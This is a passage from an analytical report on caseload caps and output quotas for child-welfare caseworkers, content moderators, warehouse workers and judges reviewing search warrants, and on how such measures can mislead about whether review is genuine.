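Labriola and colleagues relied on staffing records, interviews, group discussions and a survey taken after the caps were in place. They did not compare convictions, sentences or time in jail before and after the caps, so their findings support the claim that lawyers did more for their clients but do not establish whether defendants got better results. The state court system that introduced the caps also paid for the research. Washington's court has ordered an evaluation of its own limits after three years, which could better test whether limits improve results for defendants if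 the state starts recording case outcomes and lawyers' hours now.

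## Caseload limits for child-welfare caseworkers

Child-welfare caseworkers investigate reports of abuse and neglect and supervise children whom a court has placed in the state's care. When King County's defence lawyers reached their caseload limit, the county could tell the court that it would assign no more lawyers. A child-welfare agency can't refuse new cases in the same way, so if it has too few caseworkers, each one usually gets more children.

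Much of the job is checking on those children. In *M. D. v. Abbott*, federal appeals judge Clement (2018) listed the duties of a Texas caseworker, who must find and monitor a child's placement, arrange services, attend hearings, update medical records and see each child face to face every month. With 160 working hours in a month, a caseworker has at most 9.4 hours for each of 17 children, or 3.7 hours for each of 43, including travel and paperwork.

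### Families, children or investigations

The Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), an association of child-welfare organisations, publishes the best-known US standards. According to Clement, it recommends that caseworkers with Texas's range of duties have no more than 12 to 15 children each. Its limits for other work are usually summarised as 12 active investigations a month, or 17 families receiving services at home. The trial court in the Texas case considered both the CWLA's standards and those of the Council on Accreditation, which has since merged into Social Current.

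Whether a caseworker complies with a caseload limit can depend on the unit the limit counts. For example, a caseworker might supervise nine families with 22 children between them and also have three new investigations.

| What the rule counts | Limit | This caseworker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 17 | 9 | Within the limit |
| Children | 17 | 22 | Five over |
| Active investigations | 12 | 3 | Within the limit |

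Separate limits also don't account for the combined load. Counted by family, this caseworker has about half of one full load (9 ÷ 17) and a quarter of another (3 ÷ 12), for a total of 0.78 full loads. Counted by child, the total is 1.54.

Whether children or families are the fairer unit for a caseload limit depends on the cases. A caseworker with 16 children from 16 families is within a limit of 17 children but may have 16 homes to visit. Four siblings count as one family but may live in several foster homes. In Texas, only about 65 per cent of sibling groups were placed together.

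### Indiana's statute and *Price*

In 2015, Indiana law required the Department of Child Services to employ enough case managers in each region to keep caseloads at no more than 12 active assessments, which include investigations, or 17 children receiving ongoing services. The department had to report its caseloads every year and produce a written plan if they were too high.

Mary Price, a case manager in Marion County, alleged that her caseload was 43 children. She had been over the caseload limit for four years, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court rules that DCS employee can proceed with caseload claims*. In July 2015 she sued on behalf of herself and her colleagues, seeking a judicial mandate, an order that compels an official to carry out a legal duty. The trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously ended it on 28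 August 2017.

Justice Slaughter (2017), in *Price v. Indiana Department of Child Services*, accepted that the limits were mandatory. Price lost for these reasons:

- A court can issue a mandate only for a specific act that leaves the official no discretion, such as ruling on a permit application. The statute required a result and left the department to decide how to achieve it.
- Price did not identify a specific act. Her own brief conceded that the method was up to the department.
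- Enforcing the limit would draw judges into the department's daily business.
- The legislature meant the limit to benefit the public in general, so the statute gave her no right of her own to sue.

Price could still file a civil-service complaint about her own caseload. But if she won, the department would have to reassign the extra children on it to her colleagues, who might have no room in their own caseloads.

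The Washington Supreme Court also called its caseload limits for public defenders mandatory, but a judge can respect those limits by not ordering a lawyer to exceed them. Price, however, needed a judge to order a department to hire people. The state argued that hiring takes money, which is the legislature's responsibility, according to Indiana Public Radio's *State Supreme Court Considers DCS Caseload Lawsuit*.

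WFYI's *State Supreme Court Won't Force DCS To Comply With Caseload Limits* (2017) reported that only one of Indiana's 19 regions met the limits at the time. Both broadcasters described the limit as an average, but Slaughter wrote that no case manager could oversee more than 17 children. If Price had 43 children and ten colleagues had 14 each, the average would be 16.6, and a region judged by its average would comply despite her caseload.

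Indiana's legislature changed the limits in 2019. The amended statute is usually summarised as allowing 12 assessments, 12 families receiving services at home, or 13 children living away from home. It reportedly keeps the duty to maintain enough staff in each region. If so, a caseworker would probably find it no easier to sue. The new limits are worth checking against the current Indiana Code before relying on them.

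### How a federal court intervened in Texas

Texas had no caseload limit when lawyers for children in its long-term care sued in 2011. In June 2014, nearly half of its caseworkers had at least 21 children, 22 per cent had at least 26, and nearly 10 per cent had at least 31. Clement saw reason to doubt that these figures showed the full workload.

The children's lawyers relied on the US Constitution, which gave them an advantage over Price. In 2015, the trial court found that the state was exposing children in its custody to an unreasonable risk of harm. The appeals court agreed that Texas had violated the children's rights by leaving them with overburdened caseworkers, according to Justia's summary of *M.D. v. Abbott* (2019). In 2019, it upheld orders for workload studies but struck out a provision on face-to-face visits, according to the same summary.

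The caseload orders required the Texas Department of Family and Protective Services to study how many children a caseworker could safely handle and to set a standard based on the answer. Supervisors would use the standard as guidance, not as a strict cap, when they assigned cases, and the department would use it to set hiring goals.

The study never took place. Instead, in December 2019 the two sides agreed, with the court's approval, to use a guideline of 14 to 17 children per caseworker. They also agreed on 14 to 17 investigations for people who investigate abuse in foster care, and 14 to 17 tasks for inspectors. Three different units of work are unlikely to have the same safe range, so the figures look like a negotiated compromise. The upper end for caseworkers is also two children above the CWLA's.

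### How the monitors counted

The court appointed monitors to check the state's compliance. In a report filed in January 2023, the court monitors (2023) explained how they calculated caseloads for the first half of 2022:

1. The state sent them monthly data on every worker who had at least one child in permanent state custody.
2. They counted all the children assigned to each caseworker, including those in temporary custody.
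3. They calculated the share of caseworkers with 17 children or fewer.
4. They interviewed 178 caseworkers from 65 counties, whom they had selected themselves, and went through each caseworker's list child by child.

The state's data were mostly accurate, with the number of children matching exactly for 93 per cent of the caseworkers and within one for 98 per cent. The share of caseworkers within the guideline rose from 74 per cent in January to 85 per cent in June. Over those months, the number of caseworkers with any children assigned grew by 2 per cent, while the number of children assigned to staff with permanent-custody cases fell by 6 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from there being fewer children to supervise.

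### How accurate counts still misled

The counts were accurate, but the overall figure of 85 per cent did not show the large differences between employers. St. Francis, a private contractor that had taken over casework in one region, had only 53 per cent of its caseworkers within the guideline. Another contractor, OCOK, had 97 per cent within it in June but only 61 of 102 caseworkers by September, so its June figure alone would have been misleading.

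An average caseload would have hidden even more. The report's figures imply an average of roughly 13 children per worker with a permanent-custody case, which is below the guideline range, but 232 caseworkers had 18 or more children, including 17 with more than 25.

New Mexico tried to avoid this problem in a corrective action plan it agreed to after settling a similar lawsuit. According to the children's lawyers' *Amended Notice of Arbitration* (2024), the state promised that, by the end of 2023, no worker would have more than 200 per cent of the standard caseload. A limit on each worker's caseload reveals every badly overloaded worker even when the average is low, but this one still allowed up to double the standard. The promise did not produce enough staff, and Searchlight New Mexico reported that only 20 per cent of primary caseworkers met the standards in mid-December 2025.

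Counting trainees also raised the Texas compliance rate. New caseworkers there have what the state calls a graduated caseload, which starts with fewer children and grows as they gain experience. Of the 176 interviewed caseworkers whose data the monitors could compare, 147 were within the general guideline, but 41 of them were on graduated caseloads. Leaving those 41 out reduces the compliance rate from 84 to 79 per cent. A trainee with a personal limit of, say, eight children could also have 12 and still count as compliant.

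The main count covered only people with caseworker job titles, so a child assigned to a supervisor disappeared from it. An agency could improve its compliance rate by moving children from overloaded caseworkers to their supervisors. The court monitors therefore calculated supervisors' workloads separately. They treated seven caseworkers, or 17 children, as one full load:

**supervisor's workload = caseworkers supervised ÷ 7 + children ÷ 17**

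A supervisor who oversees six caseworkers and handles one child's case has about 92 per cent of a full load, and one who handles four children's cases has 109 per cent. On average, 83 per cent of the supervisors who had children's cases were above a full load. But the number of these supervisors fell from 43 to 25 between January and June, so moving children's cases to supervisors does not explain the state's improvement.

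The largest distortion probably came from work that no caseload figure included. Texas lacked placements for some children, so caseworkers took shifts looking after them. Of the 120 state-employed caseworkers interviewed, 96 reported such shifts, and 28 of those 96 spent more than 35 hours a month on them. If 35 hours came out of a 160-hour month, a caseworker with an official caseload of 17 children would have about 7.4 hours for each, the same as with a caseload of nearly 22 and no shifts. Some of the shifts were voluntary or outside normal hours, so they may have lengthened the working week without reducing the time for casework.

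The monitors also gave no weight to secondary assignments, in which a caseworker helps with a child who appears on someone else's list.

### The dispute over ending supervision

In late 2024 the appeals court removed the trial judge, Janis Jack, for what it called her "highly antagonistic demeanor" towards state officials. She had held the state in contempt three times. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the US Supreme Court declined in 2025 to reconsider the decision. Judge Randy Crane now has the case.

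The monitors' latest reports, released in June 2026, cover 2023 and 2024. They found that more than 82 per cent of caseloads were within the guideline and described the department's performance as strong. Three private contractors exceeded the guideline: St. Francis, 4Kids4Families and EMPOWER, which managed about 3,000 children in and around Dallas.

Caseload counts can also mislead when some of the staff are temporary. A count taken while EMPOWER had caseworkers on loan from the state would have made the company look more stable than it was. According to KSAT's *More than $350M in foster care reforms, oversight* (2026), the state made its own caseworkers in the area transfer to the company or leave, and many soon quit. The state then lent EMPOWER experienced caseworkers, who went back to their own jobs in late 2025. Staffing problems persisted, and the state ended the contract in July 2026,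 after two children in the company's care had died.

At a hearing that opened on 20 October 2026, Texas asked Crane to end the monitoring. The state has spent more than $320 million since 2019 on court-ordered improvements, including $66 million on the monitors, according to Infobae's *Texas pide poner fin a 15 años de supervisión federal* (2026). The $66 million gives some idea of what thorough outside checking can cost, though the monitors examine much more than caseloads. The state says it has built systems that work. The children's lawyers reply that it is still handing foster care to contractors and that the improvements are too recent to rely on. Crane does not appear to have ruled by late October.

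The number of Texas children in long-term foster care also fell from about 12,000 in 2011, when the case began, to about 6,800 in 2025, according to KSAT's *Federal judge to weigh Texas bid to dismiss 15-year-old suit* (2026). A 2021 law made it harder to remove children from their parents for neglect. The department reports that the children who still enter care often have more serious trauma or behavioural problems. A caseload of 17 may therefore mean more work now than in 2011, and the guideline has no equivalent of Washington's case credits to account for the difference.

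### Whether visits took place

A smaller caseload gives a caseworker time to visit children, but it does not prove that the visits happen or achieve anything. Texas often sent secondary workers to see children whose own caseworkers were too busy or too far away. The department called them "I See You" workers, and their main task was to confirm that the child was still there. Clement wrote that trial evidence strongly suggested these visits were perfunctory. The workers often failed to meet children in private, as policy required, and the children did not feel comfortable telling a series of strangers about their problems. Caseworkers then used the secondary workers' notes to plan the children's care.

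Some recorded visits never happened. In Florida, four-year-old Rilya Wilson was missing from state care for about 15 months before officials noticed in 2002. Her caseworker had reportedly filed reports of visits she had not made. In Philadelphia, a contractor was supposed to visit the family of Danieal Kelly, a disabled 14-year-old who died of neglect in 2006. A federal jury later convicted several of the contractor's managers and employees of fraud, and press accounts of the trial described invented visit records. These cases show that a log entry alone is weak evidence of a visit, although a few well-known scandals can't establish how common falsification is.

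The Texas monitors' interviews might not catch this kind of lie, because a caseworker who had invented a visit could repeat the story. The court's special masters, who studied the department before the monitors began work, had proposed a more informative record. Their *Special master's proposed implementation plan* (2017) called for the department to report how many required visits took place and whether the worker saw the child apart from caregivers and other children. An auditor could then ask the child or the foster parent about a particular visit.

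### Whether smaller caseloads helped children

One argument for lower caseloads is that overworked caseworkers quit, and children then have to start again with a new one. A widely quoted 2005 study in Milwaukee reportedly found that about 75 per cent of children with one caseworker reached a permanent home, compared with about 18 per cent of those with two. The study did not test caseload limits. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of turnover, because children who stay in care longer have more time to lose a caseworker.

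Staffing changes usually coincide with other changes. In December 2016 Texas approved 828 more caseworkers and raised caseworkers' pay by $1,000 a month, according to Texans Care for Children's *Foster care lawsuit policy brief* (2017). Any later fall in turnover could have come from the higher pay, the smaller caseloads or both. Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi seeks end to federal oversight of its child welfare system* (2026) reported the state's claim that its average caseload and caseworker turnover have both fallen. Mississippi made this claim while trying to end a court case, and the claim does not show that one change caused the other.

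Evidence on safety is even harder to interpret. Federal monitors have overseen Michigan's foster care for 18 years, yet the rate of abuse and neglect rose from 5.6 victimisations per 100,000 days in care in 2021 to more than 14, according to CBS News' *Michigan has spent $40 million trying to fix foster care*. The report gives no caseload figures, so the increase is not evidence against caseload limits, but it suggests that long court supervision may not be enough to keep children safe.

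The Texas staff who investigate abuse in foster care offer a more direct comparison between caseloads and performance. Between July 2021 and June 2022, their number grew from 64 to 83, while open investigations fell by 24 per cent. By June 2022, 82 of the 83 were within the guideline of 17 investigations, and 84 per cent had five or fewer. But in papers unsealed in October 2026, Texas admitted that it started only 79 per cent of its most urgent abuse investigations within the required 24 hours, Infobae reported. The caseload and deadline figures come from different periods, and investigators may have been busier later.

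## Quotas for content moderators

Many content moderators must meet an output quota, whereas public defenders and child-welfare caseworkers ask for fewer cases so that they can give each one more time. Moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, usually after software or another user has flagged them. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted 15,000 people reviewing content for Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by outsourcing companies.

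When a user complains about a removal, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social media platforms to have qualified staff supervise the decision and not to rely on automated means alone.

### Daily targets and handling times

A moderator's quota often combines a daily number of items with an average handling time, the mean number of seconds spent on each. An auditor rechecks a sample of each moderator's decisions to score accuracy, and software logs the time the moderator spends away from the screen. A moderator who falls short can lose a bonus, a good shift or the job.

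The best-known early account comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where the contractor Cognizant moderated content for Facebook. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes a moderator, under the pseudonym Miguel, who made up to 400 decisions a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his count fell into the 200s. He could ask a policy expert about a difficult post, but waiting for an answer slowed him down.

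Christopher Gray moderated Facebook content in Dublin for a contractor, CPL Resources. He told Barrett that team leaders set daily "game plans" and expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item. He handled 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 when the queue backed up.

Valera Zaicev, who also worked for CPL, reviewed apparent threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics, often in several languages. While he worked in Facebook's own building, his target was 60 to 80 items a day, which allowed at most six to eight minutes each. After he moved to a building run by CPL, the target rose to 350 a day, which left at most 82 seconds each. He said that moderators under this kind of pressure tend to leave up material that perhaps should come down.

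Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed. A spokeswoman also told Newton that the stories he had heard did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a quota. Miguel had no formal quota, but a manager who demands an explanation for a low count has set a minimum in practice.

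Later accounts describe even shorter times. Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá, had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes a moderator who told the labour-rights group Equidem that he had to clear 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift.

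| Moderator | Items a day | Reported seconds per item | Most seconds the shift allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel, Phoenix | Up to 400 | Under 30 | 72 | Newton |
| Gray, Dublin | 600–800 | 30–60 | 36–48 | Barrett |
| Álvaro, Bogotá | 900 | About 15 | 28 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Equidem's interviewee | 700–1,000 | 7–12 | 29–41 | IHRB |

The maximum times assume eight hours of uninterrupted work, except for Álvaro, whose nine-hour shift included two hours of breaks. Gray's two targets partly conflict, because 600 items at 60 seconds each would take ten hours. For the other three moderators, the reported time per item was roughly half the maximum or less. They may have spent the rest of their shifts tagging videos, waiting for new items or reading policy updates. Dividing their hours by the number of decisions they made would therefore greatly overstate the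 time they spent judging each item.

A quota set as an average lets a moderator spend longer on a hard item, but the moderator must then spend less time on others. A moderator who must average 30 seconds per post and spends five minutes on one has to decide 27 others in 20 seconds each to make up the time.

### Accuracy scored by agreement

An accuracy target might seem to protect against rushing, since careless moderators would make more mistakes. But the accuracy score in Phoenix measured whether moderators and auditors agreed:

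**accuracy score = audited decisions that match the auditor's ÷ all audited decisions**

Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 for audit. Another Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's work. A decision counted as correct only if Miguel had chosen the same action as the auditor and, for a removal, the same reason. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct.

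Suppose a post looks like a threat but quotes a song, and it takes three minutes to find that out. If nine in ten auditors would remove the post without checking, a moderator who removes it immediately has a 90 per cent chance of matching the auditor's decision. A moderator who spends three minutes checking and correctly leaves it up has a 10 per cent chance. Removing the post without checking therefore helps the moderator meet the daily target and is likely to produce a better accuracy score.

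The small audit sample adds to the pressure. If auditors disagree with three of 50 decisions, the moderator scores 94 per cent, below Facebook's target of 95. A moderator whose decisions auditors would accept 97 per cent of the time would still miss the target by chance in about one week in five. Newton reported that falling below 95 put a moderator's job at risk, although the Phoenix site as a whole scored about 92.

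Moderators could appeal when auditors marked them wrong. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned, which suggests that many of the auditors' first judgments were unreliable. Gray lost a dispute over a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest. He had deleted it because he thought it showed a violent death, but the auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked Gray wrong and restored the picture. Gray and another Dublin moderator told Barrett that CPL dismissed them after their scores slipped to the mid-90s, below Facebook's general goal of 98 per cent.

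Agreement scoring has a legitimate purpose, which is to get thousands of moderators to apply the same rules. Facebook's policy chief, Monika Bickert, told Barrett that the company's detailed rules aimed to remove as much discretion as possible. Agreement is also better evidence of accuracy if the auditor spends longer on the item and does not see the moderator's answer first. But agreement can't show that a reviewer exercised independent judgment. If a company scored its reviewers against its software's recommendations, a reviewer who accepted every recommendation would get a perfect score.

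### The TikTok lawsuits of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 a moderator named Frazier sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, over the psychological harm of the work. The case ended without a ruling on the merits. Lawyers in a later case alleged that the companies got her fired on Christmas Eve.

Reece Young and Ashley Velez, who had moderated TikTok videos for two contractors, brought the later case in March 2022. WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022) reported their allegation that moderators had to review videos "for no longer than 25 seconds" with more than 80 per cent accuracy. By November, Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022) alleged requirements of up to 1,000 videos a day, 15 seconds per video and up to 90 per cent accuracy. Goldman's *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators'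 Lawsuit* (2023) summarised the accuracy requirement as up to 95 per cent.

These figures may come from different teams or dates. They are also not all independent, because the lawyers cited the Bureau's article about Colombia for the 15-second figure.

Young and Velez alleged that moderators had to choose exactly the flags that TikTok's own staff would have chosen. TikTok's software tracked time away from the videos, and the companies withheld pay for breaks that were longer than allowed. Slow moderators got worse shifts and fewer promotions.

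ByteDance replied that it takes content moderation seriously but could not be liable for injuries covered by workers' compensation, Courthouse News reported. It also argued that it had not prevented the contractors from adopting the safety measures the plaintiffs wanted.

Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the unfair competition claim but let the lawsuit continue. He sent Velez's claims to arbitration, and in February 2025 he refused to let Young represent other moderators, as Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Content Moderator Denied Class Status in Mental Harm Case* (2025) reported. Young settled that August on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). The court therefore never established what the quotas were. The case concerned harm to the moderators, so the court also did not examine whether moderators working at that speed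 made sound decisions.

### What moderators' unions want

In April 2025 moderators' unions formed a global alliance with support from the international federation UNI Global Union. That June the alliance called on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and other companies to adopt eight protocols, which appear in the federation's *The People Behind the Screens*. The federation surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries. It was campaigning for change and does not claim its sample was random, so its findings show what some moderators experience but not how common those experiences are.

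A moderator in Tunisia said that daily targets had more than doubled in a year and that people skipped meals and toilet breaks to reach them. Many moderators reported playing videos at double or triple speed, and those at one site had to watch two streams at once. Some said bonuses for speed and output made up as much as half their pay. Some employers provided tools that blur disturbing images, but moderators often left them off because they could not label images accurately through the blur and their performance scores fell.

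On quotas and exposure, the protocols ask companies to:

- set no quotas for the most disturbing material, and limit exposure to it to one hour a day and five hours a week;
- set realistic targets for other work and adjust them for its complexity;
- tell applicants the targets before they take the job;
- have people, not automated systems, evaluate performance, and let workers challenge automated decisions about pay and dismissal;
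- employ enough staff that nobody has to skip a break to meet a target.

The exposure limit caps hours to protect moderators' health. A company could obey it and still demand a decision every ten seconds during the permitted hour, so the alliance also wants to abolish quotas for this material.

None of the four companies named is known to have accepted that demand. Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company, signed a global labour-rights agreement with UNI Global Union in late 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. The union has worse relations with Telus, another large contractor, which it accuses in *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* of firing union activists who moderated for TikTok in Türkiye.

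Other recent disputes have been about job losses more than speed. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin reportedly went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. A month later, according to widespread reports, TikTok proposed cutting hundreds of moderation jobs in the UK shortly before a planned vote on union recognition. The company described the cuts as a reorganisation. In Kenya, former moderators for Meta's contractor Sama have pursued a long-running lawsuit over their dismissal and working conditions.

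Such cuts could give each remaining moderator more work, or less if the software takes over enough of it. Outsiders need figures on both staff and decisions to tell which has happened.

### What the Digital Services Act discloses

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish some of these figures at least every six months. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) lists the staffing information:

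- the people who moderate content for the EU, broken down by official language;
- their qualifications and language skills;
- the training and support they receive.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates so readers could compare platforms. Companies had to publish their first reports in the new format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

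The breakdown by language can show gaps that the total does not. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok reported 6,354 moderators in the first half of 2024, but only six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Eight people covered Croatian and also reviewed posts in Serbian.

### Available time per decision at TikTok

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems made 94.1 per cent of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Both articles draw on TikTok's transparency report, which is the source to check before relying on these numbers.

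The available time per human removal follows from these assumptions:

- All 3,738 moderators worked 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, or 1,040 hours each, without holidays, breaks or training.
- They worked only on EU content.
- Each of the remaining 5.9 per cent of removals, about 6.1 million, took one human decision.
- The moderators made no other decisions.

**3,738 × 1,040 hours × 60 ÷ 6.14 million removals ≈ 38 minutes per removal**

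The last assumption is certainly wrong, and it makes 38 minutes far too high. Moderators also watch videos that turn out to be acceptable, and someone has to consider appeals. The DSA requires platforms to count the measures they take, so most decisions to leave a video alone do not appear in the reports. The true figure depends almost entirely on how many of those decisions there were.

| Share of reviewed items that moderators removed | Human decisions | Available time per decision |
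|---|---|---|
| All | 6.1 million | 38 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 61 million | 3.8 minutes |
| 1 in 50 | 307 million | 46 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 614 million | 23 seconds |

The same published numbers are therefore consistent with both several minutes of careful review and a pace faster than Álvaro's quota required.

The number of hours is also uncertain, because a headcount does not show how many moderators worked part-time, left during the period or spent their days on appeals and training. If they averaged 20 hours of actual review a week, every time in the table would fall by half. If the headcount leaves out some of the contractors' staff, the true available time is higher.

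Article 42 also does not require reporting the number of human decisions in each language. If Estonian-speaking moderators each had ten times as many posts to review as French-speaking moderators, the EU-wide average would barely change, because so few moderators speak Estonian.

The unit being counted can also change. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok's total for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time. A moderator can judge most comments much faster than a long livestream, so including them makes the average review time harder to interpret.

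The number of moderators fell by 41 per cent between the October 2024 report and the latest one. Moderators might now spend less time on each decision, or software might be handling cases that people used to decide. To find out, a regulator would need the total number of human decisions, including decisions to leave content up, and the hours moderators spent making them, both broken down by language.

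### California's warehouse-quota law

California has required a different kind of disclosure from warehouse employers since January 2022. Its law, AB 701, makes them reveal the quota itself. As usually summarised, it covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses, and has these main provisions:

- The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota and of the penalties for missing it.
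- The worker does not have to meet a quota that prevents meal breaks, rest breaks, use of the toilet or compliance with safety law.
- A worker who believes a quota has interfered with these rights can request a copy of it and 90 days of personal speed records.
- If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it.

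In the best-known enforcement case, California's Labor Commissioner reportedly fined Amazon about $5.9 million in June 2024 for 59,017 violations at two warehouses. The Commissioner found that Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas. It reportedly argued that it did not need to provide the notices because it assessed workers against their peers. The current text of the law and the outcome of the appeal still need to be checked.

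Amazon's argument resembles Facebook's denial that its contractors enforced quotas. A company can discipline its slowest workers without setting a numerical quota, but workers still have to keep up. Comparison with peers may even be harsher than a fixed target, because the required speed rises whenever colleagues work faster.

AB 701 applies only to warehouses, so it does not help moderators or insurers' doctors. A similar law for reviewers would have to cover handling-time scores and rankings as well as daily totals. It would also have to make companies disclose how they calculate accuracy, because a reviewer penalised for disagreeing has a reason to approve whatever the software recommends. Disclosure would give workers and regulators a document to challenge, though it would not itself lower an excessive quota. The fine against Amazon was for missing notices and not, as far as is known,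 for setting targets too high.

### How speed bonuses can undo a cap

A caseload cap does not stop an employer from rewarding speed. Suppose a regulator allows a claims reviewer at most 100 files in an eight-hour day, an average of 4.8 minutes each. If the company pays a bonus for handling times under a minute, the reviewer can sign all 100 files in less than 100 minutes and spend the rest of the day on other duties. The company has obeyed the cap, and dividing the working day by the number of files still gives 4.8 minutes.

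Even a small bonus can matter. Álvaro's base salary was only slightly above Colombia's minimum, and meeting his targets for output, timekeeping and accuracy could raise it by a quarter. California's laboratories similarly got around an earlier limit on Pap slides by paying screeners per slide. Discipline can have the same effect if reviewers risk a bad evaluation for using the full time allowed.

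A cap meant to protect genuine review therefore also needs a ban on pay and penalties tied to speed, like the one mortgage companies accepted after the robo-signing scandal. To enforce the ban, an inspector would have to see the bonus formula, the handling-time targets and the reasons for recent dismissals, because a count of cases includes none of these.

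## Whether more time makes a review more genuine

Caseload caps and minimum review times are based on the assumption that reviewers will use the time they have, and that using it will help them catch mistakes. Reviewers may leave the time unused, for example because they earn bonuses for speed. But even a reviewer with no reason to hurry may skim a file, or read it closely and still accept a wrong recommendation.

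### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police in the United States generally need a judge's permission to search a home or a phone. An officer describes the evidence in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it gives a reasonable basis for expecting the search to find evidence of a crime. Utah's judges do this online, and the system records when they open and decide each application.

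In *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley used these records to time 33,465 applications that nearly 120 judges received between March 2017 and January 2020.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 seconds | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s |
| Retracted | 1,453 | 30 seconds | 6 min 32 s |
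| All | 33,465 | 57 seconds | 3 min 3 s |

The judges approved more than 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually. They finished reviewing 3,684 applications, or 11 per cent, within a minute. These times may overstate how long the judges spent reading, because they include time spent editing the warrant or answering the phone.

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. An adult who reads nonfiction at the average speed of 238 words a minute would need just over four minutes to read it. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved affidavits. But much of an affidavit is standard wording or an account of the officer's experience. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which would take about two minutes to read. A judge who went straight to the facts could have read them in the typical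 approval time, with just under a minute left to think and issue the warrant.

If judges read affidavits from start to finish, longer ones should take longer. But the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some judges left files open for hours, which may have hidden differences of a minute or two. Length did have a statistically significant relationship with review time once the researchers controlled for other factors, so judges took some account of it.

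Court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge may approve an application quickly because the judge has already read and denied an earlier version, or because several applications from one investigation repeat the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues removed both kinds of application from the data, and their main findings held. They also removed requests for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which follow a standard form, and the median approval time rose by only 21 seconds. KSL NewsRadio reported that the Utah judiciary has said the study contains some inaccuracies.

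Quick review predates the online system. In a 1985 study, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

### What a fast approval can show

A high approval rate can mean that the applications are good. Police have reason to submit only those they expect to succeed, and the legal standard is fairly low. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 applications are sound. A judge who approves them all unread is right 95 per cent of the time. A careful judge who rejects 40 of the 50 bad ones and approves the rest approves 960, a rate only four percentage points lower.

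The same difficulty affects the override rate, the share of a software system's recommendations that human reviewers change. A rate of 2 per cent might mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To tell which, someone has to know how many recommendations were wrong. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such baseline for warrants and do not know how long a proper review should take.

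The longer times for denials do not show that spending more time leads judges to reject more applications, either. Doubt can itself prolong a review, and a judge who denies an application must also give a reason. Former prosecutors spent about two minutes longer on each application than other judges, and their odds of approving one were about 30 per cent lower, but they may simply have known what to look for.

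The researchers learned more by reading the files. They read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, expecting most to be justified, and found several with very thin evidence or an overly broad search. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, although the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another spent 39 seconds on a warrant that authorized police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner. The error was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the final warrant would have noticed it.

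Those examples show that some very fast reviews were inadequate, but not that a required delay would have fixed them. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a mandatory timer would keep officers waiting but "may have no effect" on how long judges spend reviewing.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

Better evidence on the effect of time comes from the US patent office, where examiners get an average of 19 hours per application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allowance by 10 to 15 per cent, and examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

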